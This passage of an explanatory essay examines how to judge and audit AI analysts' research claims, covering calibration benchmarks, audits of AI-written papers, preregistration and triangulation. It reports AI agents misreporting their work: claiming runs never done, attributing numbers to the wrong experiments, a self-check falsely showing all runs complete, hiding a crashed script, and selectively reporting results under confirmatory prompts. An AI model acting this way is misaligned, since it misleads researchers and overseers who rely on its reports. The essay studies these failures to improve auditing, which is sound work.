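Later models can at least rank hypotheses. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. Claude Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.752 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.737, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

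A model can rank hypotheses well and still have a poor Brier score. If half of the hypotheses are true, a model that gives 30% to every true one and 10% to every false one ranks them perfectly, but its Brier score is the average of 0.49 and 0.01, which is 0.25. The real models also gave probabilities that were too low overall, though the error was milder.

Low probabilities might be sensible in ordinary research, where far fewer than half of such hypotheses may be true, whereas Igoe and colleagues deliberately balanced their set. But telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse, so the unusual base rate is not the whole explanation. The models also changed their probabilities by more than individual results justified.

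### Why factual recall is a poor guide

The most widely quoted figures on whether models stay within the limits of their knowledge come from tests of memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, although it leaves out lucky guesses because they are scored as correct.

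The rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, compared with 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, so OpenAI's newer flagship guesses more than the one it replaced. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, so about 5% of all its responses were wrong answers. At a rate of 50%, 21% would have been wrong.

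Hallucination rates on factual recall don't show whether Gemini's confidence in a new finding about diet deserves more trust than GPT's. When a model can't recall a fact, it can decline to answer, and someone else can look the fact up. But no source has settled whether juice causes diabetes, so readers need a graded probability for that claim. A system that declined to comment on every new diet claim would have a hallucination rate of zero but wouldn't help them.

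The errors also have different causes. A wrong answer to a factual question comes from a gap in what the model learned. The juice result could be wrong because the cohort has no data on exercise, and a model with a flawless memory would still get 1.20 from the same records. A low guessing rate does matter for the background facts in an AI analyst's report, such as whether an earlier trial exists and what it found.

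### A thousand claims and fifty answers

Directly measuring an AI analyst's calibration on diet claims would be slow and imprecise. Suppose the analyst rates 1,000 claims about diet and chronic disease at 70% each, and researchers settle 50 of them over the next twenty years. If the analyst is calibrated, we would expect about 35 of the 50 to be true. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. Even for a perfectly calibrated analyst, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%, which is two standard errors either side of 70%.

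A test this loose often misses large faults. If only 60% of the system's claims were true, the result would still fall in that range about two times in three. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 settled claims. The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent, but claims from the same cohort are not, because one badly measured confounder can invalidate dozens of them at once.

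Even in mathematics, where ground truth is strong, a model's forecasts of its own success are hard to evaluate when it has few successes. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's forecasts with its results on 92 open conjectures, of which it solved nine. The AUROC was 0.718, but with only nine successes, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. One of the two lists of conjectures contained a single success, which the model had rated below most of the failures on that list.

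For diet claims, the bigger problem is that the 50 settled claims are not a random sample of the 1,000. Researchers settle the claims that are cheap, quick and ethical to test, such as those about vitamin pills or blood pressure. Suppose 70% of the settled claims are true but only 30% of the other 950 are. The system looks perfectly calibrated on the settled claims, but only 320 of its 1,000 claims are true. If we assume nothing about how the two groups compare, we can conclude from 35 true claims out of 50 only that between 3.5% and 98.5% of all the claims are true.

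Drawing the 50 claims at random would fix this only in theory, because nobody could test most of the claims drawn.

### Calibrating on claims that resolve soon

One approach is to measure and correct the system's calibration on claims that people can check within months, then trust its probabilities on claims that take longer to check. This works if there are enough quickly checkable claims, the answers used to check them are right, the system can become calibrated on them, and its calibration carries over to the slower claims.

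Plenty of claims resolve quickly. Igoe and colleagues had 32,000 such claims for training in each of three areas of biology. Forecasts of replication also resolve fairly soon, and *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes them as a way to give decision-makers calibrated signals about research claims.

Whether the answers are right depends on what the system is supposed to be calibrated about. In genetics, one of the three areas, a hypothesis counted as true if a published study had found a strong enough association in the predicted direction. That standard is reasonable for genes because people inherit them more or less at random. For diet, the equivalent would be whether a second cohort finds the same association. Confounded associations replicate too, so a system trained on that standard would learn to be confident about confounded claims.

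Systems can become calibrated on quick claims. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, using the Brier score as its reward. Afterwards, its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 3 percentage points on average. Another version, trained on a different proper scoring rule, reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820, better than either frontier model. Rescaling a model's stated probabilities worked nearly as well for calibration, but working out the rescaling requires known correct answers.

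It is doubtful whether any of this carries over to slow claims. Igoe and colleagues tested a similar kind of transfer by training a model on two of their three areas and testing it on the third. By Brier score, it kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the drug experiments but only 26% on genetics. Calibration transferred but discrimination did not, so a system trained this way might give probabilities in a new field that match how often claims turn out true, yet do little to separate true claims from false ones.

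Even the good calibration may not extend to diet, because half of the hypotheses were true in each of the three areas. A model that had learned to centre its probabilities on 50% would therefore still be centred correctly in the third area. In the search of 10,000 food-disease pairs, only 1% were real. Evidence that raises a probability from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by about 2.3, so it raises a probability of 1% to only about 2.3%. A system that still started from 50% would report a probability of 70% for claims that are almost all false.

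Claims that can be checked quickly also tend to lack the biases that make slower ones hard to judge. A feeding trial of oats and cholesterol takes weeks and assigns the oats at random, so a system trained on such trials isn't penalized for ignoring who exercises. The system would get better practice from cohort findings that trials later tested, with the trial results hidden. The 64 matched pairs of trials and cohort studies would suit this well, but 64 is barely more than 50, and a language model has probably already read about many of the trials.

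Testing a system on claims that can be checked soon is still worthwhile because failure is informative. If only half of its 90% claims about next month's laboratory results come true, there is no reason to believe its 90% claims about cancer in 2045. Success on the short-term claims is much weaker evidence for the long-term ones than failure is against them.

### Verdicts that move while the estimates stay put

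An AI analyst can also report sound numbers but draw an unsound conclusion from them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex a question that 73 human teams had worked on: whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each run produced a plan, a set of estimates and a written verdict. Some runs used a neutral prompt, and others used a confirmatory one with instructions to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

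| Agent and prompt | Estimates that were significant and negative | Runs whose verdict supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, but the share of its estimates that did so rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. That second increase is small enough to be chance, although 20 runs can't rule out a modest real shift. Anyone who checked only the full set of estimates would have concluded that the prompt had very little effect.

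Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. Claude Code stated in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt and in eight of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. One such rule required at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Claude Code declared support in at least ten of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule, compared with two of the nine neutral runs without one.

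This can't be the whole explanation. A drop from 11 plans to eight could easily be chance. Also, 18 confirmatory runs declared support and only 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight with a rule declared support too, while none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule did. It matters more that the written conclusions cited a rule from the plan in ten neutral runs but only two confirmatory ones. Strict counting rules like the one above also fell from six plans to two. So a rule protected the verdict only if it was demanding and the agent applied it at the end. In one run, the agent adopted a new rule after seeing the results, counting how many estimates pointed in the right direction whether or not they were significant.

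This result may not generalise to all AI agents, because Codex's verdicts barely changed. This was despite its plans under the confirmatory prompt more often counting a result on either of two immigration measures as support, which gave the hypothesis two chances.

Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for welfare, without asking for a particular result, had little effect. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from two to five and Codex's from three to four, but both increases could be due to chance, and the average estimates hardly changed. This is closer to Asher and colleagues' findings than to Miao and colleagues'. It is also some evidence against the idea that many attempts are enough for a belief to steer the result, since Claude Code fitted about 53 models per neutral run. But unlike these agents, Miao and colleagues' agents had to choose one model out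 of 100 as their finding.

Human analysts also reach conclusions that don't closely follow their estimates. In the original study, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. A simple precaution with an AI analyst is to fix the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion before the analysis, then have a separate program apply it to the complete table of estimates.

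### Four kinds of uncertainty

A reader can't tell from a single probability why a claim might be wrong or what would help settle it, so an AI analyst's report should separate four things.

Sampling error is the easiest part of a finding's uncertainty to report, because statistical software calculates it. It is also the part readers are most likely to mistake for the total uncertainty.

The m-value summarises where one result falls among those from alternative analyses, but readers also need to know which analytic choices change the result. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* about open-ended questions, such as whether people should fear death. They built a system that shows the decisions behind each answer and lets the user change them, because they argue that a set of differing answers doesn't explain why the answers differ. In the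 juice example, "adjusting for body weight lowers the ratio" is more useful than a range alone.

Likely bias covers confounding, bad measurements and any other source of error shared by every analysis of the same data. Software cannot calculate it from the data. The AI system can name the most plausible bias, calculate how large it would have to be to explain the finding, and give the record of similar claims, such as the prediction interval from the matched trials and cohorts.

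Finally, an AI system should report the chance that it did not do the work as described. Human researchers rarely report this, but most of the AI-written papers that Lee and colleagues collected failed on honesty. The estimate should come from audits of the system's earlier reports. The system's own assurance is weak evidence, because a model that invents a result can also invent the assurance.

A statement for the juice finding might look like the one below. Its spread of analyses, number of foods and audit record are invented.

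> In this cohort, 6% of adults who drank two glasses of fruit juice a day developed type 2 diabetes within ten years, compared with 5% of other adults. The risk ratio is 1.20, and chance alone could account for values between 1.13 and 1.28. The probability that juice itself raises the risk is about 70%, meaning that more adults would develop diabetes within ten years if they all drank two glasses of juice a day than if they all drank the same amount of water. Across 400 other defensible analyses of the same records, 95% of the ratios fell between 1.08 and 1.27. Most of the lowest came from adjusting for body weight, which may remove part of the effect. The cohort has no data on exercise. If inactivity doubles the risk of diabetes, and half of the juice drinkers but only a quarter of the others are inactive, that would explain the whole result. Based on past comparisons of cohorts with trials,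 a trial could plausibly find a ratio from 0.77 to 1.87. A second AI agent reran the saved code and got the same numbers, but nobody has compared the full logs with this report. Auditors found that the logs contradicted the main result in 6 of this system's last 100 reports. The system tested 40 foods and drinks and chose this finding because the association was the strongest. Nobody has yet settled any of the system's claims about long-term effects of diet, so there is no track record for judging the 70% estimate.

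The 70% is a judgement that starts from the matched pairs. If they are a fair guide, a cohort ratio of 1.20 goes with a true effect above 1.00 about 79% of the time. Allowing for a 6% chance that the main number is wrong, which would put the claim at 50%, lowers this to 77%. I subtracted the other 7 points because the association was chosen as the strongest of 40, and choosing that way tends to select the most biased associations along with the largest real effects. Someone else might subtract 3 points for that, or 20.

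For the same reason, the statement gives "about 70%" instead of 71.5%. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise number too much even when a model is well calibrated on average, and that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised fields.

### GRADE ratings and softer verbs

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE, a standard system that rates the certainty of the evidence for each estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies normally starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, disagreement between studies, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs of selective publication. They can raise it if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect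 instead of creating it.

The juice finding would start at "low" and probably drop to "very low" because nobody recorded exercise. That grade is a fair warning, and it has two advantages over a percentage. Reviewers have to give a reason for each change, and four broad grades don't imply more precision than the evidence supports.

GRADE was built for reviews of human research and has gaps when the analyst is an AI. It covers disagreement between studies but has no separate category for disagreement between analyses of the same study, or for the chance that a reported analysis was never carried out. Its ratings also can't be scored for accuracy the way probabilities can. If half of all "low certainty" claims turn out true, no one can say whether the reviewers were too strict or too lenient, because "low" doesn't correspond to a number. Because so much evidence on diet starts at "low", claims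 with very different chances of being true often end up with the same grade. An AI analyst could reasonably give both a GRADE rating for the evidence as a whole and a probability for the specific claim.

In papers on diet, it is more common to soften the verb and write that juice "is associated with" or "is linked to" diabetes instead of "causes" it. This is a different claim, not a more cautious version of the same one. In the confounded cohort, the probability that juice is associated with diabetes is above 99.9%, but the probability that juice causes it is zero. A paper that reports the association and then advises people to drink less juice makes the causal claim without giving it a probability.

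Sometimes the reader needs only the association. An insurer trying to predict which customers will develop diabetes can use the juice result without knowing whether the real cause is a lack of exercise, but someone deciding whether to give up juice needs to know that.

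## Auditing the record of an AI's work

According to the sample statement about fruit juice, a second agent had rerun the code, but nobody had compared the full logs with the report. That comparison means auditing the record: the code, the logs of what ran, the analyses the AI analyst discarded, and the prompts it received. Checking only the finished paper is much quicker, but the paper contains only what the analyst reported about its work.

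### What each kind of check can find

A careful reader can find many faults from the paper alone, such as an obvious confounder that the analysis ignores or an abstract that contradicts a table. Software can spot some impossible numbers. If 20 people each give a whole-number answer, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is a mistake. A program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics reported with them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues note in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) that when researchers ran it on about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers, roughly half of the papers had at least one inconsistency.

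But a paper can be perfectly consistent and still describe work that never happened. Finding that out takes the record.

| Part of the record | What it can reveal | Example from the juice study |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An analysis that differs from its description | The model leaves out exercise, which the paper lists as an adjustment |
| Logs | Runs that failed or never started, and numbers from the wrong run | The paper reports 400 alternative analyses, but only 320 ran |
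| Discarded analyses | Selective reporting | The ratio of 1.20 was the highest of 40 |
| Prompts | Pressure towards one answer | The user asked for the strongest link the data could support |

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured how much the record helps an auditor. The researchers gave two open-source research systems an invented task, so that neither could rely on published answers. Both systems used test results to decide which experiments to report, which amounts to p-hacking. Both also sometimes used only part of the data, or generated their own, without mentioning it in the paper. An AI auditor looking for faults like these was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

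Those systems are now old, but better models won't remove the basic limitation, because a reader can't see an omission in a text that never mentions it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) makes the same point about AI reviewers. If a system had fabricated all its supporting experiments, a reviewer with only the text couldn't tell.

### The 114 papers that failed

*Into the Unknown* reports that 114 of 135 papers by nine AI agents failed on honesty. The AI judge had the code and logs as well as the papers. Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping categories. In 90 submissions the paper and the code didn't match, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two submissions presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

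A submission fails if it has a single bad item. If up to a tenth of the items could fail instead, the three best agents would do noticeably better, with GPT-6 Astra rising from 11 passes out of 15 to 13 and Claude Opus 5.5 from four to nine. But the other six agents would still have no passes in 90 attempts.

The agents were also poor at auditing themselves. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was complete or correct. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments left out one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had run. The program used the script's list instead of the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

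The exact number of failures depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. The two disagreed about eight submissions, and nobody has established which was right. The total of 114 failures might have been considerably lower with a different judge, though Claude Opus 5.5 still failed 18 of the 30.

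### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers in these papers were misattributed rather than invented by the agent. They traced individual numbers from 18 submissions back to the agents' files. Of the 211 that were reported results, 158 came from the right place, 47 existed in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source in the files. The estimate is weighted to account for how the researchers drew the sample.

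A misattributed number looks just like a correct one on the page, with a plausible size and the right number of decimal places. One paper gave its new method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another reported that a quantum method multiplied the number of certain operations by 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that one step had taken.

In the juice study, an error like this might be a sentence that gives a risk ratio of 1.20 "after adjusting for exercise", when the files show 1.20 without the adjustment and 1.13 with it. An auditor who searches the files for 1.20 will find it and accept the sentence. In the study, simple searches like this accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

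Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around each match in the files. It repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered numbers, and certifies the real number only if it matches better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable to the right result. However, it certified only about a quarter of all numbers. The rest need a closer look, although most of them were traceable too.

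They conclude that the typical failure is misattribution rather than invention. The evidence supports this well for numbers, but it doesn't cover statements about the work itself. Some papers reported ten repeats of an experiment when the agent had run nine, which is false whether or not the agent meant to deceive. The two problems also need different remedies. If software copied each number into the paper from a labelled results file, most misattributions would disappear, but an agent could still describe a run that never happened.

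Auditors also need to check more than the headline numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about as well on integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tracing program certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The official judge examined only two or three points about numbers in each submission. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may get its headline results right and be less careful with the rest, but they have not tested this.

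### Would an epidemiologist's agent do better?

The problems in *Into the Unknown* came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, so its failure rates may not apply to epidemiology. In most runs the agents worked for hours and had to design their own experiments. An analysis of an existing cohort is usually shorter, which leaves less unfinished work for an agent to misreport.

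The closest evidence comes from *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In nine runs the model wrote its own statistical plan before analysing the data, and in another nine it followed one the researchers had written. The researchers compared the model's results with those of a published analysis.

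The written results matched the logs in nearly all the runs, which is much better than in *Into the Unknown*. Most of the serious errors were in the code. In seven of the nine runs where the model wrote its own plan, including all six that used the Chat and Code versions of Claude, one analysis included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The code wrongly excluded values exactly at the cutoff, like writing "over 40" instead of "40 or over". Nothing crashed, and the median time to improvement was almost the same as in the published analysis. Comparing the paper with the log would not have revealed the error, because both gave 5,794.

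A good plan did not guarantee good code either, and the two best plans led to two of the worst analyses. When the researchers supplied the plan, most runs included the right number of eyes, but many put the number of injections into the statistical model although the plan excluded it and explained why. In four of the eight completed runs, the hazard ratio linking better starting vision to reaching good vision was between 1.22 and 1.26 instead of 1.43. In another run, the first script crashed and the agent reported results from a corrected one without mentioning the crash.

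This was one model and one dataset, and the model could recall some of the published results when asked. It apparently didn't copy them, since it recalled the correct figure of 5,978 and still reported 5,794. But the published study may have influenced its choice of methods, so an agent working on an unfamiliar dataset could do worse.

Coding errors may also be harder to notice in epidemiology. A physicist might catch one because a simulated system gains energy when it should conserve it, but a risk ratio of 1.15 that should have been 1.20 doesn't look wrong.

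### Can AI reviewers do the checking?

An AI analyst can produce a finding for a couple of dollars, so people can't fully audit every one. AI reviewers could do some of the auditing if they have access to the record. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for reading the code. One wrote that an AI had found a bias that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone". These comments show that AI reviewers can find such problems, but not how often they miss them or raise false alarms.

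The evidence on written feedback is less encouraging. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same ten years of trading data for a large stock-market fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. Each agent wrote a report, revised it after reading reviews by two other AI agents, and revised it again after reading the five top-rated reports. The table shows the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points of change per year.

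| Feature of the market | First report | After written reviews | After top-rated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted bid-ask spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised bid-ask spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Written reviews left the disagreement almost unchanged. After the reviews, 42% of the agents changed at least one measure, but on the questions with the most disagreement, their estimates were about as likely to move away from the middle of the group as towards it. The reviews may still have been useful, since a review can correct a mistake without settling which of two reasonable measures to use.

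The top-rated reports had a much larger effect. According to Gao and Xiao, these reports narrowed the range of estimates by 80% to 99%, but only where the agents settled on the same measure. The range grew for two of the six questions.

The way the agents measured trading volume shows that they were imitating the reports rather than evaluating them. Volume rose by about 6% a year in dollars but fell by nearly 5% in shares, because the price of a share roughly doubled over the decade. Two of the top-rated reports used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the final estimates were no more correct than the first ones. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore very weak evidence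 that they are correct.

AI models may also judge their own work too kindly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and colleagues showing that language models can recognise and prefer their own output. An AI analyst might therefore reject a person's correction to its analysis. It is less clear whether models also favour others from the same company. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the 30 submissions, it was more lenient than the official judge mainly towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between companies could easily be due to chance.

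### When agreement means little

When six separate runs all find 5,794 eyes, their agreement is weaker evidence that the count is correct if the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two AI systems each get 10% of analyses wrong, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time, so the chance that they are wrong when they agree is 1 ÷ 82, or about 1.2%. If instead the second system repeats 80% of the first one's errors, both are wrong 8% of the time and right 88% of the time. The chance that they are wrong when they agree is then 8 ÷ 96, or about 8.3%, which is only slightly below the 10% error rate of one system alone.

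Repeated runs of one model are closer to the second case, but they can still disagree. The eye study also tested its model in a third mode, Cowork, which gave it more freedom to choose its methods. When the model wrote its own plan in that mode, two of the three runs found the correct answer, 5,978. Even without a published answer, the disagreement between runs would have given someone a reason to inspect the code.

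Changing the model can help too. In the stock-market study, 87 of the 100 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured market efficiency one way, and all 50 running Claude Opus 4.6 measured it another way. A thousand more Sonnet runs would probably have revealed little about the method Opus used. But all 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a straight-line trend to the measure or its logarithm, which only 35% of human teams had done in an earlier study of similar questions. Both models come from the same company, but other companies' models may do the same.

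People and AI systems can also make the same errors. In the eye study, the published analysis didn't account for the correlation between measurements from the same patient. The AI runs didn't either, so they agreed with the human experts on a point where both were wrong.

### Registering a plan before the agent sees the data

A workable audit starts before the analysis. When a researcher preregisters a study, others have to trust that the researcher hadn't already looked at the data. That condition is easier to enforce with an AI agent, because the operator can keep the data out of its workspace until a public registry has stored a time-stamped plan.

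The plan for the juice study would give the estimand, the adjustments, the treatment of missing answers and the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. It would also state every limit exactly, such as "aged 40 or over". The agent could later depart from the plan for a good reason, as long as the report labelled the change.

A user could get around preregistration by registering 20 plans and publishing only the one that worked, so the registry would have to show all 20. A user could also test the analysis on a private copy of the data before registering a plan. Nobody can prevent this with NHANES because anyone can download it, but UK Biobank controls access to its data and could require a plan before granting it. The model may also have learned about a well-known dataset from published papers during training.

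Agents don't yet reliably keep the records an audit needs. Lee and colleagues required files such as a time-stamped plan written before the evaluation runs, but in 128 of the 135 submissions, some records were missing or inadequate.

### Keeping a complete log

The software that runs the agent should write the log, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. The log should record the full prompts, every command and its output, each file the agent opened, and all failed or discarded analyses. The list of opened files helps auditors check whether results are independent. During a trial run, Gao and Xiao noticed that agents sharing a file system could read each other's reports, so results that looked independent might not have been.

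Authors are least likely to volunteer the analyses they discarded. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an Epoch AI study by Owen in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it.

### How many steps should a person recompute?

A complete log may be too long to read, but an auditor can recompute a random sample of its steps. A step might be an exclusion, the recoding of a variable, a fitted model, or a number copied into the report. The auditor should draw the sample after the work is finished, so that nobody can take extra care over the steps that will be checked.

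If a share p of the steps are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n steps contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 5% of the steps are wrong, the auditor needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So the auditor has to recompute 59 steps. Rarer errors require much larger samples:

| Share of steps that are wrong | Steps to recompute for a 95% chance of finding an error |
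|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

In a short analysis the number is slightly lower, because each correct step the auditor checks makes the remaining steps more likely to contain an error. If ten of 200 steps are wrong, checking 51 is enough. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. An auditor who misses one in five needs to check 74 steps instead of 59.

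To recompute a step, the auditor has to work it out again from the plan and the data. Rerunning the agent's line of code would only reproduce the agent's result, which in the eye study is 5,794.

A random sample can easily miss a single disastrous mistake. If one of 200 steps is wrong, a sample of 59 has only a 30% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore always check the exclusions, the coding of the exposure and outcome, the model formula and the main result, and use the random sample for everything else.

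Checking 59 steps at ten minutes each takes about ten hours, which is hard to justify for a finding that cost two dollars. For a system that writes hundreds of reports, it makes more sense to check the main result in a random sample of them. The juice statement's audit record, with 6 contradicted results in 100 reports, would come from a sample like this. That record is compatible with a true rate of contradicted results anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The rate describes the system as a whole and doesn't show whether a check would contradict the juice report's main result.

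### Bringing in a system of different origin

A second AI system, preferably from another company, can repeat the whole analysis at little cost. It should receive the registered plan and the raw data, but not the first system's code or results. The auditor then compares the two analyses at each stage: the number of people left after each exclusion, the number of cases in each group, and the final estimate. A person can start looking for the error at the first mismatch. In the eye study, the first mismatch could have been in the number of eyes, long before the final results.

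The second system also has to be good at reviewing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Song's finding that a reviewer running a different model from the system it checks can catch errors that a reviewer running the same model misses, but that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence.

A simple program that traces numbers can complement a language model. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence for each number, it accepted nearly all the traceable ones but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among numbers the researchers had not used to tune their methods, Opus and the tracing program both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. An auditor could let through the numbers that both accept and spend the time saved on the others.

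### What no audit can show

An audit covers only the work in the record. If a user ran the analysis 30 times on a private computer and submitted only the log of the last run, that log could be complete and accurate, but an auditor couldn't tell from it that the user had selected one run out of 30. The model's written reasoning isn't a full account either, because it may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

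An audit also can't show whether the data are accurate. The auditor can confirm that the agent read "two glasses a day" correctly from the file, but not that the participant drank two glasses.

An audit of the record also can't show that a causal claim is true. The juice study could pass all of these checks and still be confounded by exercise.

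## Testing a causal claim without the decisive experiment

Settling the juice question would take a ten-year trial, but epidemiologists have several ways to test a causal claim without one. An AI analyst can run most of these tests in an afternoon, so people reading its findings need to know how each test can go wrong.

### The argument from triangulation

Triangulation means testing one causal claim with several methods whose likely biases are unrelated. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, set out the case for it, which runs roughly as follows:

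1. Each available method may give a biased answer.
2. The main biases of the different methods are unrelated.
3. The methods address the same causal question, and their results agree.
4. If the claim were false, unrelated biases would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.
5. So the claim is probably true.

Suppose each method has an 80% chance of showing harm if juice is harmful, and a 30% chance of showing harm if it is harmless. Someone who starts out 50% confident that juice is harmful should move to 73% after one result that shows harm. If three methods with independent errors all show harm, the probability rises to 95%. If the three share one bias, so that they are right or wrong together, the probability stays at 73%. Nearly all the benefit of using three methods therefore depends on premise 2.

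Premise 3 is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Lawlor and colleagues compare cohorts, drug trials and genetic studies of blood pressure and heart disease. All three found that lower blood pressure reduces the risk, but the reduction was largest in the genetic studies and smallest in the trials. Duration may explain that order, because the trials lasted 4.6 years on average and the cohorts 13.2, while a gene affects blood pressure for life. Bias is an unlikely explanation, because the main biases would have exaggerated the effect in the trials and cohorts. The duration explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, so it needs its own test, such as whether the benefit grows in longer trials.

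### Biases that only look unrelated

Statins lower LDL cholesterol by blocking an enzyme, and some people inherit variants of that enzyme's gene that have much the same effect. If blocking the enzyme also affects the heart in some other way, a statin trial and a study of these variants will misjudge LDL's effect on heart disease in the same direction, even though they look like very different kinds of evidence. Lawlor and colleagues would therefore not count this pair as triangulation. They would pair the trial with a study of variants that lower LDL by a different route.

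An AI analyst is most likely to make the simpler mistake of adjusting the juice cohort by regression, then by matching, then by weighting, and reporting that the three methods agree. These methods make different statistical assumptions, but none of them can adjust for exercise if nobody recorded it. Lawlor and colleagues say that it would be "clearly wrong" to take such agreement as a sign of the right causal answer. The commentary *Triangulation in biomedical research* adds that different methods can share an error in the data, such as a misclassified outcome. If the health records miss diabetes in people who rarely see a doctor, every design that uses those records will miss the same cases.

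Nobody can prove premise 2, but researchers can test parts of it. If the main worry is that wealth biases the cohort study, they can check whether people with a given gene variant are richer than people without it. A clear difference would show that the genetic study shares the cohort study's bias. If the two groups are similarly wealthy, this bias is less likely, but other factors could still bias the genetic study.

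### Choosing the methods that agree

Suppose an AI analyst tries ten methods on the juice question, finds three that show harm, and reports only those three. If juice is harmless and each method has an independent 30% chance of showing harm anyway, at least three of the ten will do so 62% of the time. If juice is harmful, at least three almost always will. The three results should therefore raise a reader's confidence that juice is harmful from 50% to only 62%, not 95%.

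The analyst can report the other seven and still dismiss each unwelcome result with a sound objection, because every method has a well-known flaw. The agents with opposing views on immigration did something similar when they raised a fair criticism only against estimates that conflicted with their persona.

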